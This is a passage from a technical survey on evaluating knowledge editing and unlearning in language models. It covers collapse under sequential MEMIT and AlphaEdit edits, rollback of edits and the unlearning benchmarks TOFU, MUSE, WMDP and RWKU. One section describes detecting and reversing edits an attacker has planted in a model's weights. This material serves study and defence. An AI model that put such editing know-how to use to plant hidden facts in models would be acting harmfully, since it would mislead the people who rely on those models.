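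Their argument has three steps. First, they rebuilt the matrices of Llama 3 from only the strongest parts. The parts that made up 5% of the total strength recovered about 63% of the model's original GLUE performance. Next, they added random changes of equal size to different groups of parts. Changes to the strongest parts did severe damage, while changes to the weakest did hardly any. Finally, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100 and measured what happened to the strongest parts. With $\hat W_0$ and $\hat W_t$ for the matrices rebuilt from these parts before editing and after round $t$, the similarity is

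$$\mathrm{LS}_t=\frac{\langle\hat W_t,\hat W_0\rangle}{\|\hat W_t\|\,\|\hat W_0\|},$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way. By round 20, individual main directions had rotated until they were almost at right angles to the originals, and the model had collapsed.

This similarity is a poor early warning because it dropped sharply only after about round 15, whereas edit success and GLUE scores deteriorated rapidly after round 10. The second step also seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' argument that a model is most fragile along its weakest directions. Both could be right, because Ren and colleagues analysed the spread of a model's internal vectors rather than its weight matrices, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on abilities directly.

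They also built a filter, REVIVE, that removes any component of an update that would involve the main input or output directions. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, it raised MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 from 62.3 to 95.6. Models edited with the filter kept about 86% of their GLUE performance on average, while those edited with MEMIT alone were near zero after 3,000 edits.

REVIVE's filter also limited weight growth. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 without the filter and to 163 with it. We therefore can't tell from REVIVE's success whether the rotation or the growth caused the harm.

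MOSE, the editor that Xu and colleagues propose, helps to separate them. It multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the output directions but leaves the norm and every $\sigma_i$ unchanged. After 4,000 edits to Llama 3, MOSE's reliability was 0.99, and the paper reports that the edited models kept 95.7% of their general abilities. Some rotation is apparently tolerable if the weights don't grow. The rotations may have been small, though, since MOSE computes them to disturb existing knowledge as little as possible.

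### Making a sequence equivalent to a batch

The same edits can have very different effects when they are made in one batch and when they are made in sequence. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 sequential edits, while models edited with a single batch of 10,000 still worked. The number of edited facts alone therefore can't explain the failure.

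They derived a sequential update that gives the same result at each step as one batch containing all the edits so far. In simplified form, it is

$$W_{j+1}=W_j+\lambda\,(v_{j+1}-W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A_{j+1}$ is a running total over the keys of existing knowledge and of every edit so far, so the editor doesn't have to store the edits one by one. The editor computes the target value $v_{j+1}$ from the original model's weights. Ordinary sequential editors compute it on the model they have already changed, which allows the feedback loop described in the norm-anchor paper.

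The analysis also gives upper limits on how much the weight norm can grow over $t$ edits:

| Kind of editor | Growth of the limit | Relative size at 1,000 edits | At 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $t$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Protects earlier edits | $1+\ln t$ | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Equivalent to a batch | constant | 1 | 1 |

The numbers give only each limit's growth rate, not its size, because each limit has its own constant. The limits are also worst cases, and they hold only if keys and required changes stay within fixed bounds. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that these bounds can grow with the weights near a collapse. With the history-aware version of MEMIT, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, as performance collapsed. The logarithmic limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a long run of edits is safe.

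The batch-equivalent MEMIT remained effective in practice. On Qwen3-8B, its CounterFact success fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests a test of 200 questions, and with so few questions the drop could easily be chance. The share of neighbouring facts answered correctly fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, so the edits were still slowly damaging the model. The equivalence is exact only when editing one layer, or several layers with independent targets, and rounding errors can build up over a long run.

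### Why reports on AlphaEdit disagree

Published results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B range from excellent to total failure after a similar number of edits:

| Study | Facts per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 1 | Sharp decline after about 2,000 edits |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | Reliability of 0.90 after 4,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 1 | Combined score at or below 60 by 4,000 |
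| Liu, Liu and Li | 1 | 97.3% success after 300, zero after 5,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | GLUE collapse only after 8,000 |

The number of updates explains part of this. In batches of 100, 8,000 edits take only 80 updates, and each update solves for its 100 facts together. Xu and colleagues compared 4,000 single edits with 5,000 edits in batches of ten, and report that batches do more damage. AlphaEdit's reliability was lower in the batch run (0.82 against 0.90), but the extra 1,000 edits may explain the difference.

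Studies also score edits differently. A collapsed model scores about 50 when the test compares two probabilities, and 0 when the new answer has to be the most probable one. Some studies define failure by edit success and others by GLUE, and a model can fail on one without failing on the other. The exact model version also varies between studies, and *BetaEdit* and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* both use the Instruct version of Llama 3.

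The same editor name can refer to different algorithms in different papers. *BetaEdit* includes the history term in every locate-then-edit method, even MEMIT, which originally had none. This is probably why "MEMIT" has not collapsed after 5,000 edits there but reaches its collapse point after 400 in the norm-anchor paper. The order of the edits can also matter. Anand used AlphaEdit to apply the same 1,000 edits to Qwen in three orders, and the resulting MMLU scores were very different.

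None of this fully explains the difference between the second and third rows. Both studies applied CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, yet Xu and colleagues' three scores would give a combined score of about 83 at the point where the other study found 60 or less. The cause could be the order or choice of edits, the settings or the code. A paper that gives a collapse point should state the number of facts per update, the exact model, the score and its threshold, and whether the editor protects earlier edits. It should also repeat the run with the edits in several orders.

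Surviving many edits isn't enough if the edits don't work in ordinary use. All the edit success figures in this comparison come from probabilities or top predictions. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, most editors had almost no success after 1,000 sequential edits. The checkpoints should therefore also test free generation.

### Repeated unlearning requests

Requests to delete knowledge also arrive one after another. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible problems when a developer handles each request by modifying the model produced by the previous one. Knowledge deleted in earlier requests may return (unlearning rebound), knowledge that the model should keep may erode (retention drift), and general performance may decline.

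The protocol for edits needs only small changes. Let $a_s(t)$ be the model's accuracy on the forget set of request $s$ after it has processed request $t$. Lower is better, down to the level of a model that never saw the material. The historical forget score and the average rebound are

$$H(t)=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}a_s(t),\qquad B(t)=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}\big[a_s(t)-a_s(s)\big].$$

Suppose the first request lowers accuracy on its forget set from 90% to 25%, and accuracy rises back to 55% after the twentieth request. The rebound for the first request is 30 points, nearly half of what the unlearning had removed. The evaluator should report the largest rebound alongside the average, because an average can hide a large rebound on a single request. If accuracy returns to 90% for one request out of 100 and stays at 25% for the others, the average rebound is 0.65 points, but the person who made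 that one request has lost the whole benefit.

Testing only the newest request would miss rebound completely. It is still useful for finding out whether a method keeps working, as long as accuracy on the retain set appears next to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. These are its accuracies on questions about images:

| Method | Newest forget set, request 10 | Retain set, request 10 | Newest forget set, request 100 | Retain set, request 100 |
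|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| GA-Diff | 69.3 | 71.6 | 25.3 | 45.5 |
| MANU | 71.9 | 71.5 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| MCU | 23.7 | 91.6 | 28.7 | 75.6 |

MANU has the lowest accuracy on the forget set after 100 requests, but its accuracy on the retain set is almost as low, so the model has lost nearly everything, including what it should have kept. This general decline can also hide rebound, because a failing model gives fewer correct answers about material from old requests. A falling historical forget score is therefore a good sign only if the retain score doesn't fall too.

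MCU, the researchers' own method, trains a separate small set of weight changes for each request, always starting from the original model rather than the most recently edited one. It merges all the sets whenever a new request arrives. The model kept most of its accuracy on the retain set, though that accuracy still fell by 16 points between requests 10 and 100.

The researchers also left one request's weight changes out of the merge and found that the model had still partly forgotten that request's material. Unlearning one set of facts can therefore suppress others that nobody has asked to delete yet. To detect this, an evaluator can test the forget sets of later requests before those requests are processed. If accuracy on the fiftieth set has already dropped from 89% to 60% before its request arrives, that 29-point drop is a side effect of earlier requests, and the method shouldn't get credit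 for it when it processes request 50.

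## Undoing an edit and testing the restored model

A developer may need to undo an edit because the new answer was wrong, because the facts have changed back, or because an attacker made the edit. There are four main ways to do it:

| Method | What the developer must have stored | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Reload a saved copy | The original weights, or at least the matrices that the editor changes | The exact earlier model, without any edits made since |
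| Subtract the weight change | The change made by each edit | The earlier model if the edit was the latest one, otherwise an approximation |
| Delete a memory entry | Each edit as a separate entry in an external memory | The system as it would be without that edit |
| Edit back | The old answer | The old answer to that question, but not necessarily anything else |

Reloading is the easiest to verify. If the restored file is identical to the original, the model needs no further tests.

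Storing changes can take much less space. ROME needs only two vectors per edit. In *OneEdit*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built that stores the change from every edit. Before editing a previously edited fact, the system subtracts the old change. They write that this will "perfectly eliminate any previous edits". That is true of the latest edit, apart from rounding errors, but not of an edit in the middle of a sequence.

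### Why subtracting an earlier edit is inexact

After $n$ edits, the weight matrix is the original plus all the changes:

$$W_n=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\frac{(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^\top}{k_i^\top k_i}.$$

Each change depends on $W_{i-1}$, which already contains the earlier edits. Take two edits whose keys have length one, and let $r_1=v_1-W_0k_1$ be the change in output that the first edit needs. The second edit starts from a matrix in which the first has already moved the output for $k_2$ by $(k_1^\top k_2)\,r_1$, so it makes up only the remaining difference. Let $W'$ be the matrix that would exist if the developer had made only the second edit. Subtracting $\Delta_1$ from $W_2$ then leaves an error of

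$$(W_2-\Delta_1)-W'=-(k_1^\top k_2)\,r_1k_2^\top.$$

The error is zero only if the keys are at right angles or the first edit changed nothing.

For example, suppose one edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and a later one moves the Louvre there too. Let a single number measure how strongly the matrix's output favours "Rome", with a target of 10 for each edit, and let the keys' dot product be 0.3:

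| State of the model | Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0 | 0 |
| After the tower edit | 10 | 3 |
| After both edits | 12.1 | 10 |
| After subtracting the tower edit | 2.1 | 7 |
| If the tower edit had never happened | 3 | 10 |

The Louvre edit added only 7 because the tower edit had already supplied 3. If the model needs at least 8 to answer "Rome", subtracting the tower edit leaves only 7 and breaks the Louvre edit too.

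ROME and MEMIT search for the target value $v_2$ on the model they are editing, so $v_2$ may depend on the first edit. A batch update stores the edits for many facts as one change, so subtracting it undoes all of them. An editor that protects the keys of earlier edits must also remove the undone edit's key from its history.

To undo an edit exactly, the developer can reload the weights from just before it and repeat all the later edits. Undoing the tenth of 1,000 edits this way means repeating 990. The batch-equivalent editors described in the previous section could in principle avoid this work. Their result doesn't depend on the order of the edits, so they could remove one fact's key and value from the running totals, at least when they edit a single layer.

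### Deleting an entry from a memory

SERAC, the external-memory editor from Mitchell and colleagues, avoids the problem because adding an entry to its memory never alters the others. Deleting an entry therefore leaves exactly the system that would exist if nobody had added it, whatever the order of the edits. When the memory is empty, every question goes to the base model.

The old answer may still not return if the memory holds a second entry about the same fact. Because the order of entries doesn't matter, a newer entry also doesn't automatically override an older one. If one entry places the tower in Rome and a later one places it in Berlin, the developer has to delete the Rome entry.

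Some external memories do change old entries. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, point out that the editor MELO groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. Deleting an edit wouldn't necessarily move the centres back. Their own editor, SoLA, trains a small set of added weights for each edit, then freezes those weights along with a key that determines when to use them. It undoes an edit by removing that edit's key.

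Luo and colleagues test rollback on five edited questions. After they deleted the keys for four of the edits, the model returned to the base model's answers. For example, one edit had corrected the constellation of the star Nu Cancri from Hydra to Cancer, and the model answered Hydra again once the key was deleted. The fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked. This is a useful demonstration, but five questions are too few to give a success rate. They also describe SoLA as the first editor with controllable rollback, although *OneEdit* had described rollback in 2024.

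### What to measure after a rollback

The aim is to recover the base model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the base model wrongly placed Nu Cancri in Hydra, a successful rollback brings that error back. An evaluator should report:

- the share of in-scope prompts on which the base model's old answer has returned;
- the share on which the model still gives the edit's new answer;
- agreement with the base model on neighbourhood prompts and unrelated prompts;
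- the remaining drawdown, measured as lost accuracy on general tests;
- the share of the other edits that worked before the rollback and still work.

Other edits that the developer wants to keep may account for some of the remaining differences from the base model. In that case, the fairest comparison is with a model that has only those edits, built by reapplying them to the original weights.

Suppose a developer has made 100 edits and wants to undo 20 of them. These are invented results for two methods:

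| Test | Before rollback | After subtracting the changes | After editing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer given (of 100 prompts about the 20 facts) | 4 | 83 | 96 |
| New answer still given (of the same 100) | 93 | 6 | 3 |
| Neighbours same as base model (of 200) | 176 | 190 | 170 |
| Unrelated answers same as base model (of 500) | 480 | 492 | 474 |
| General questions right (of 1,000; base model 700) | 680 | 694 | 672 |
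| Other edits still working (of 78) | 78 | 70 | 75 |

Editing back does best on the 20 facts but increases the drawdown from 2.0 points to 2.8. Subtraction reduces the drawdown to 0.6 points but breaks eight other edits. After subtraction, the model also gives neither the old answer nor the new one on 11 prompts, so the disappearance of the new answer doesn't show that the old one has returned.

Editing papers seem to report such results only rarely. Hsueh and colleagues' 2024 survey lists eight benchmarks for generalization and locality, of which only RoundEdit changes a fact and then changes it back. Even *OneEdit*, which has rollback built in, doesn't score it separately. The closest result is a test on GPT-J in which three users edited the same fact in turn. Adding OneEdit to MEMIT raised locality from 0.328 to 0.983 but lowered reliability from 0.987 to 0.832. OneEdit also adds related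 facts from a database, so rollback may not explain the whole difference.

### Editing a fact back

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced RoundEdit in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They chose questions with several correct answers. For example, the dataset lists five institutions where James J. Lovelace was educated. They replaced one correct answer with a wrong one, restored it with a second edit, and then checked how this had affected the other correct answers.

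Their ignore rate is the share of those other answers that are less probable than before the two edits. Distortion measures how far the probabilities of all the correct answers, rescaled to add up to 1, have moved from the original. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. These are the results for GPT-J on the harder half of the data, where the correct answers have less similar meanings:

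| Editor | Success of the two edits | Distortion | Ignore rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 16.12 | 97.5 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 14.35 | 87.6 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 13.95 | 79.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 13.50 | 72.0 |
| MEMIT with several correct answers | 80.3 | 2.72 | 3.8 |

Nearly all the edits succeeded with the first four methods, but most of the other correct answers became less likely, partly because editing methods push the target's probability so high. If the base model gave each of five correct answers a probability of 0.15 and the second edit raises one to 0.90, the other four share at most 0.10, down from 0.60.

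In the last row, Li and colleagues gave MEMIT three correct answers as targets instead of one. This greatly reduced the distortion but made the edits less successful, and it requires knowing the other answers. A low ignore rate doesn't prove that the model has returned to its original state. The rate counts only decreases, so it would be zero if every correct answer had become much more probable. Distortion wouldn't reflect such a change either if all the probabilities rose in proportion.

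A second edit can also fail to remove the first. In another test, Li and colleagues edited a fact twice, with a different new answer each time. When they used MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the second edit reduced the probability of the first edit's answer by only 32%, compared with 97% for ROME.

### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Someone who downloads a model that an attacker has edited may have neither the original weights nor a list of edits. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse edits using only the edited weights. An edit has to make its new answer prominent, so they expected to find the edit in the components of the weight matrix with the largest singular values. They removed the top $k$ components from the edited matrix's singular value decomposition.

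They tested this on 310 CounterFact edits made with ROME, one per model. With $k=15$, the results were:

| Model | Original next token returned | Edited answer still given | KL from original, before reversal | KL from original, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93.9% | 1.0% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 78.7% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 24.5% | 8.99 | 1.53 |

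Removing the edit was easier than recovering the original answer. After the reversal, about 19% of GPT-J's outputs matched neither the edited answer nor the original one. In an example from GPT-2 XL, the model's original output located National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed the location to Venezuela, and reversing the edit changed it to Mexico.

The best $k$ depends heavily on the editor. Undoing MEND edits to GPT-J recovered 71% of the original tokens with $k=1$ but only 11% with $k=2$. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best result was 64%, with $k=2{,}162$. Youssef and colleagues found the best values by comparing outputs with those of the original model, which a defender wouldn't have.

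They also found that Llama 3 performed about as well on six general tasks after the reversal as it did with the edit in place. That test used $k=15$ after ROME edits and didn't compare the restored model with the original, so it can't show whether removing 2,162 of the 4,096 parts in each edited matrix is harmless. The spectral study of sequential editing found that damage to the strongest parts hurt performance badly.

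A defender has to discover an edit before reversing it. Earlier detectors classified facts as edited or unedited, but they needed a list of facts to check. Youssef and colleagues trained a model to output the new answer when given an edited matrix. For ROME edits to Llama 3, it was right 96% of the time, and 91% of the time on kinds of fact it hadn't been trained on. For AlphaEdit, it was right less than 3% of the time, perhaps because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant. They also found that removing the $k$ strongest parts of the matrix changed an edited model's continuations of unrelated text more often than an unedited model's. As $k$ went from 0 to 15, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations if edited and 1.37 if not.

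The same group had earlier reversed edits made by adding text to the prompt. These edits leave the weights unchanged, so the researchers reversed them by changing the model's input.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the strongest parts of a matrix tends to undo every edit in it. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo only chosen edits, again without the original model. Their method learns which entries within the strongest parts to shrink. They compared it with removing those parts entirely and with using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back. They assumed the old answers were unknown, so their method and AlphaEdit both used the model with the strongest parts removed as a guide to those answers.

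They made 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and undid 50. The scores are the percentages of prompts on which the most probable next token matched the reference model's:

| Edits made with | Method of undoing | Undone facts, match with base model | Other edits, match with edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | None | 28 | 100 |
| ROME | Remove strongest parts | 79 | 31 |
| ROME | Edit back | 76 | 91 |
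| ROME | Selective shrinking | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT | None | 21 | 100 |
| MEMIT | Remove strongest parts | 61 | 24 |
| MEMIT | Edit back | 59 | 77 |
| MEMIT | Selective shrinking | 59 | 55 |

The "None" rows are the baseline for the others. The edited model already matched the base model on 28% of the ROME facts, probably because both models' answers often start with the same common word. Selective shrinking recovered 48 of the 72 percentage points that the edits had changed, or two thirds.

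In these tests, editing back restored as many facts as selective shrinking and disturbed fewer of the other edits. On zsRE, selective shrinking often disturbed fewer. With MEMIT edits to Mistral 7B, for example, both methods restored nearly all the chosen facts, but editing back preserved 56% of the other edits' answers and selective shrinking preserved 85%. Standard deviations reached 13 points in the Llama 3 ROME tests, so small differences there mean little. Jiang and colleagues also found it easier to undo one edit than many. With the editor SimIE on Llama 3, selective shrinking preserved 93% of the other CounterFact edits when it undid one edit and 80% when it undid 50.

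The old answer can also come back without any change to the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents MEMENTO, a method that learns a prompt to steer an edited model towards its earlier answers. Across three models, it raised average recall of those answers by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting. The edits had evidently left some of the old knowledge in place. Such a prompt doesn't undo the edits, however, because without it the edited model still gives its usual answer. Evaluators should therefore score a rollback with the ordinary prompts they used to test the edit.

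## Scoring unlearning on forgetting, retention and utility

After undoing an edit, a developer can compare the result with the base model. After unlearning, this comparison works only for retention and utility. The unlearned model should match the base model on the retain set, which takes the place of neighbouring facts, and on general tests, whose results unlearning researchers report as utility instead of drawdown. The evaluator needs a different reference for the forget set, because the base model has the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

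### The retrained reference

The ideal reference is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. Retraining costs about as much as the original training, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls it prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. A developer would also have to find every document that contains the knowledge to be forgotten. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack, since a model may have learned one fact from many documents.

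Some benchmarks reduce the compute needed for a reference model by using small-scale fine-tuning. Researchers take a pretrained model that has never seen the material and fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain sets together, and a second copy on the retain set alone. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and compare it with the second, which serves as the reference. This method tests only knowledge from brief fine-tuning, which may not behave like knowledge from pretraining.

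A reference model without the knowledge still scores above zero on the forget set. In *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a reference model answered questions about news articles it hadn't been trained on. It scored 33.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, against 63.9 for the model trained on the articles. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on questions about invented authors before it was trained on any information about them.

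The overlap score in these tests is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. One of the correct answers in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that replaces the last two words with "Romance" gets the fact wrong but still matches eight of the ten words, for a recall of 0.8.

An unlearned model that scores zero on the data it was meant to forget differs from a model that never saw that data. It may have learned to avoid the right words or may write nonsense. If the aim is privacy, this difference is a problem, because odd behaviour on one person's data can reveal that the data was in the training set.

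### TOFU

TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, whom GPT-4 invented from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. The model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the others. Two further sets of questions, about real authors and about general facts, test knowledge that is progressively less related to the forget set.

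**The truth ratio** compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to the same question. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of each correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same style. With $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for length, because long answers would otherwise always look improbable. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training sentence more than it raises the probability of the fact.

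Suppose that before unlearning, the right genre for Montenegro has a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones average 0.12. The ratio is 0.2, so the model has clearly learned the answer. If unlearning changes these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.9. A ratio of 3 would be suspicious, because a model never trained on information about Montenegro would not be expected to give the right answer a much lower probability than the wrong ones.

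**Forget quality** compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model over the whole forget set. Let $F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ be the shares of questions on which each model's ratio is at most $x$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_x|F_U(x)-F_R(x)|.$$

Say that the reference model's ratios on five questions are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the unlearned model's are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At $x=0.65$, the shares are 0 and 1/5, and they never differ by more than that, so $D=0.2$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For $n$ questions per model, the formula in the paper's appendix works out to

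$$p\approx\min\big(1,\,2e^{-nD^2}\big).$$

A high forget quality is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models. But the result depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of 0.40 with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, 0.0007 with 200 questions, and 0.0000002 with 400. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between forget sets of different sizes, and a high value on the smallest set may only mean that it had too few questions to detect a difference.

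Maini and colleagues' own checks on Llama 2 7B show this effect and another problem. These are the p-values for three models that had undergone no unlearning, each compared with the reference model:

| Model | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 200 authors | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Never trained on any TOFU author | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Random weights | 0.0005 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

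The model in the second row has no knowledge of the forgotten authors, yet its forget quality falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 on the two larger sets, probably because the reference model has learned the style of the answers from the other authors. Forget quality measures resemblance to that reference model, so a model can lack the forgotten knowledge and still score poorly.

**Model utility** combines nine numbers. For the retain set, the real authors and the general facts, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE-L recall and a truth-ratio score of $\max(0,1-R)$, so that higher is better. They then take the harmonic mean of all nine. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72, but the harmonic mean is

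$$\frac{9}{8/0.8+1/0.1}=0.45.$$

One very poor score therefore visibly lowers the average. But the average still combines retention with utility, so a low value doesn't show whether the model forgot the other invented authors or general facts. In one of the paper's experiments, overlap scores fell sharply on the retain set, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

All four methods did poorly in the 2024 results. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the forget set's answers less likely. When Llama 2 7B was trained to forget two authors, no method got a forget quality above 0.01. On the larger forget sets, some models came close to the reference, but only after they had become unusable.

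### MUSE

MUSE uses real text. In one version, the model has to forget some BBC news articles and retain others. In the other, it has to forget the Harry Potter books and retain a fan wiki about them. Lee and colleagues set six criteria. The first three reflect what the owner of the data wants, and the rest what the developer wants:

- No verbatim memory: given the start of a passage, the model shouldn't continue it word for word.
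- No knowledge memory: it shouldn't be able to answer questions about the text.
- No privacy leakage: nobody should be able to tell that the text was in the training data.
- Utility: it should still answer questions about the retain set.
- Scalability: utility should hold up as the forget set grows.
- Sustainability: utility should hold up over several requests in a row.

The privacy score relies on a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's predictions whether it has seen a text. The attack looks at the least likely tokens in each passage, since a model usually finds even these fairly predictable in a text it has trained on. The AUC can then be read as the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it has never seen. For the reference model, which has seen neither, the AUC should be about 0.5. The score is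 the relative difference from the reference:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On the news articles, the reference had an AUC of 0.47. Before unlearning, the model's AUC was near 0, which gives a score of about −100%. An AUC of 0.94 after unlearning would give a score of +100%, and the forgotten articles would stand out as unusually unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues accept any score between −5% and +5%.

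These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B on news:

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

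Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget set less likely, but it limits how far the model strays from the original. Gradient ascent alone produces a useless model, yet it has the best privacy score of the eight methods in the study, presumably because the model assigns about equally low probability to all text. An average can mislead, as in the fourth row, where the model's knowledge score is close to the reference's but an attacker could easily identify the articles it had unlearned.

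Lee and colleagues treat lower values of the first two scores as better, even below the reference. This suits a copyright owner who wants no copying, but it conflicts with the paper's own ideal of a model that behaves like the retrained one. MUSE also measures utility only on the retain set, so it can't detect a loss of other abilities, such as arithmetic. Even on that narrow measure, utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens.

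### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests whether a model has lost dangerous expertise. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected 4,157 multiple-choice questions from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material or a step towards it, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. The unlearning method gets a collection of related papers and code but never the questions.

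There is no retrained reference, so the target score on WMDP is 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. The evaluator also runs MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality. MMLU measures utility and also shows whether the model can still handle multiple-choice questions, since a broken model would also score about 25% on WMDP. A WMDP score well below 25% would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to recognize the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

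Li, Pan and colleagues introduced a method called CUT, which shifts the model's internal states on hazardous text towards those of a novice and holds them steady on Wikipedia text. Later papers cite the same work for RMU, a method of the same kind. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr were:

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
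| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |

CUT removes some related knowledge, although the average MMLU score suggests almost no side effects. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up, while those on virology and computer security fell sharply. Virology and computer security are the closest WMDP comes to testing neighbouring facts, so a report should list their scores separately. The loss isn't surprising, since Wikipedia text on all sorts of subjects provides little information about which parts of virology to keep.

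Researchers still use the same pair of tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that, on two models, its method gets lower biosecurity and cybersecurity scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. CUT had already reduced Zephyr's cybersecurity score to chance in 2024, so an even lower score on that test wouldn't be evidence of better forgetting.

### RWKU

RWKU is a benchmark for making language models forget real people. Jin and colleagues chose 200 of the most famous, such as Stephen King, because most language models already contain knowledge about them. The unlearning method receives only the person's name and the model, so it has to generate its own training text. The benchmark tests forgetting with 13,131 items, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions and questions designed to trick the model into answering. Another 11,379 items test neighbouring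 knowledge. For example, a model that has forgotten King should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*, but not the author of the book.

RWKU keeps the three questions apart better than TOFU or MUSE. Utility has five scores of its own, for general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. These are results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over 100 people whom the model forgot one at a time:

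| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Neighbours | Factual recall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 705.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 55.7 | 48.2 | 705.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 705.1 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 712.2 |
| Training on refusals | 72.7 | 13.4 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 588.1 |
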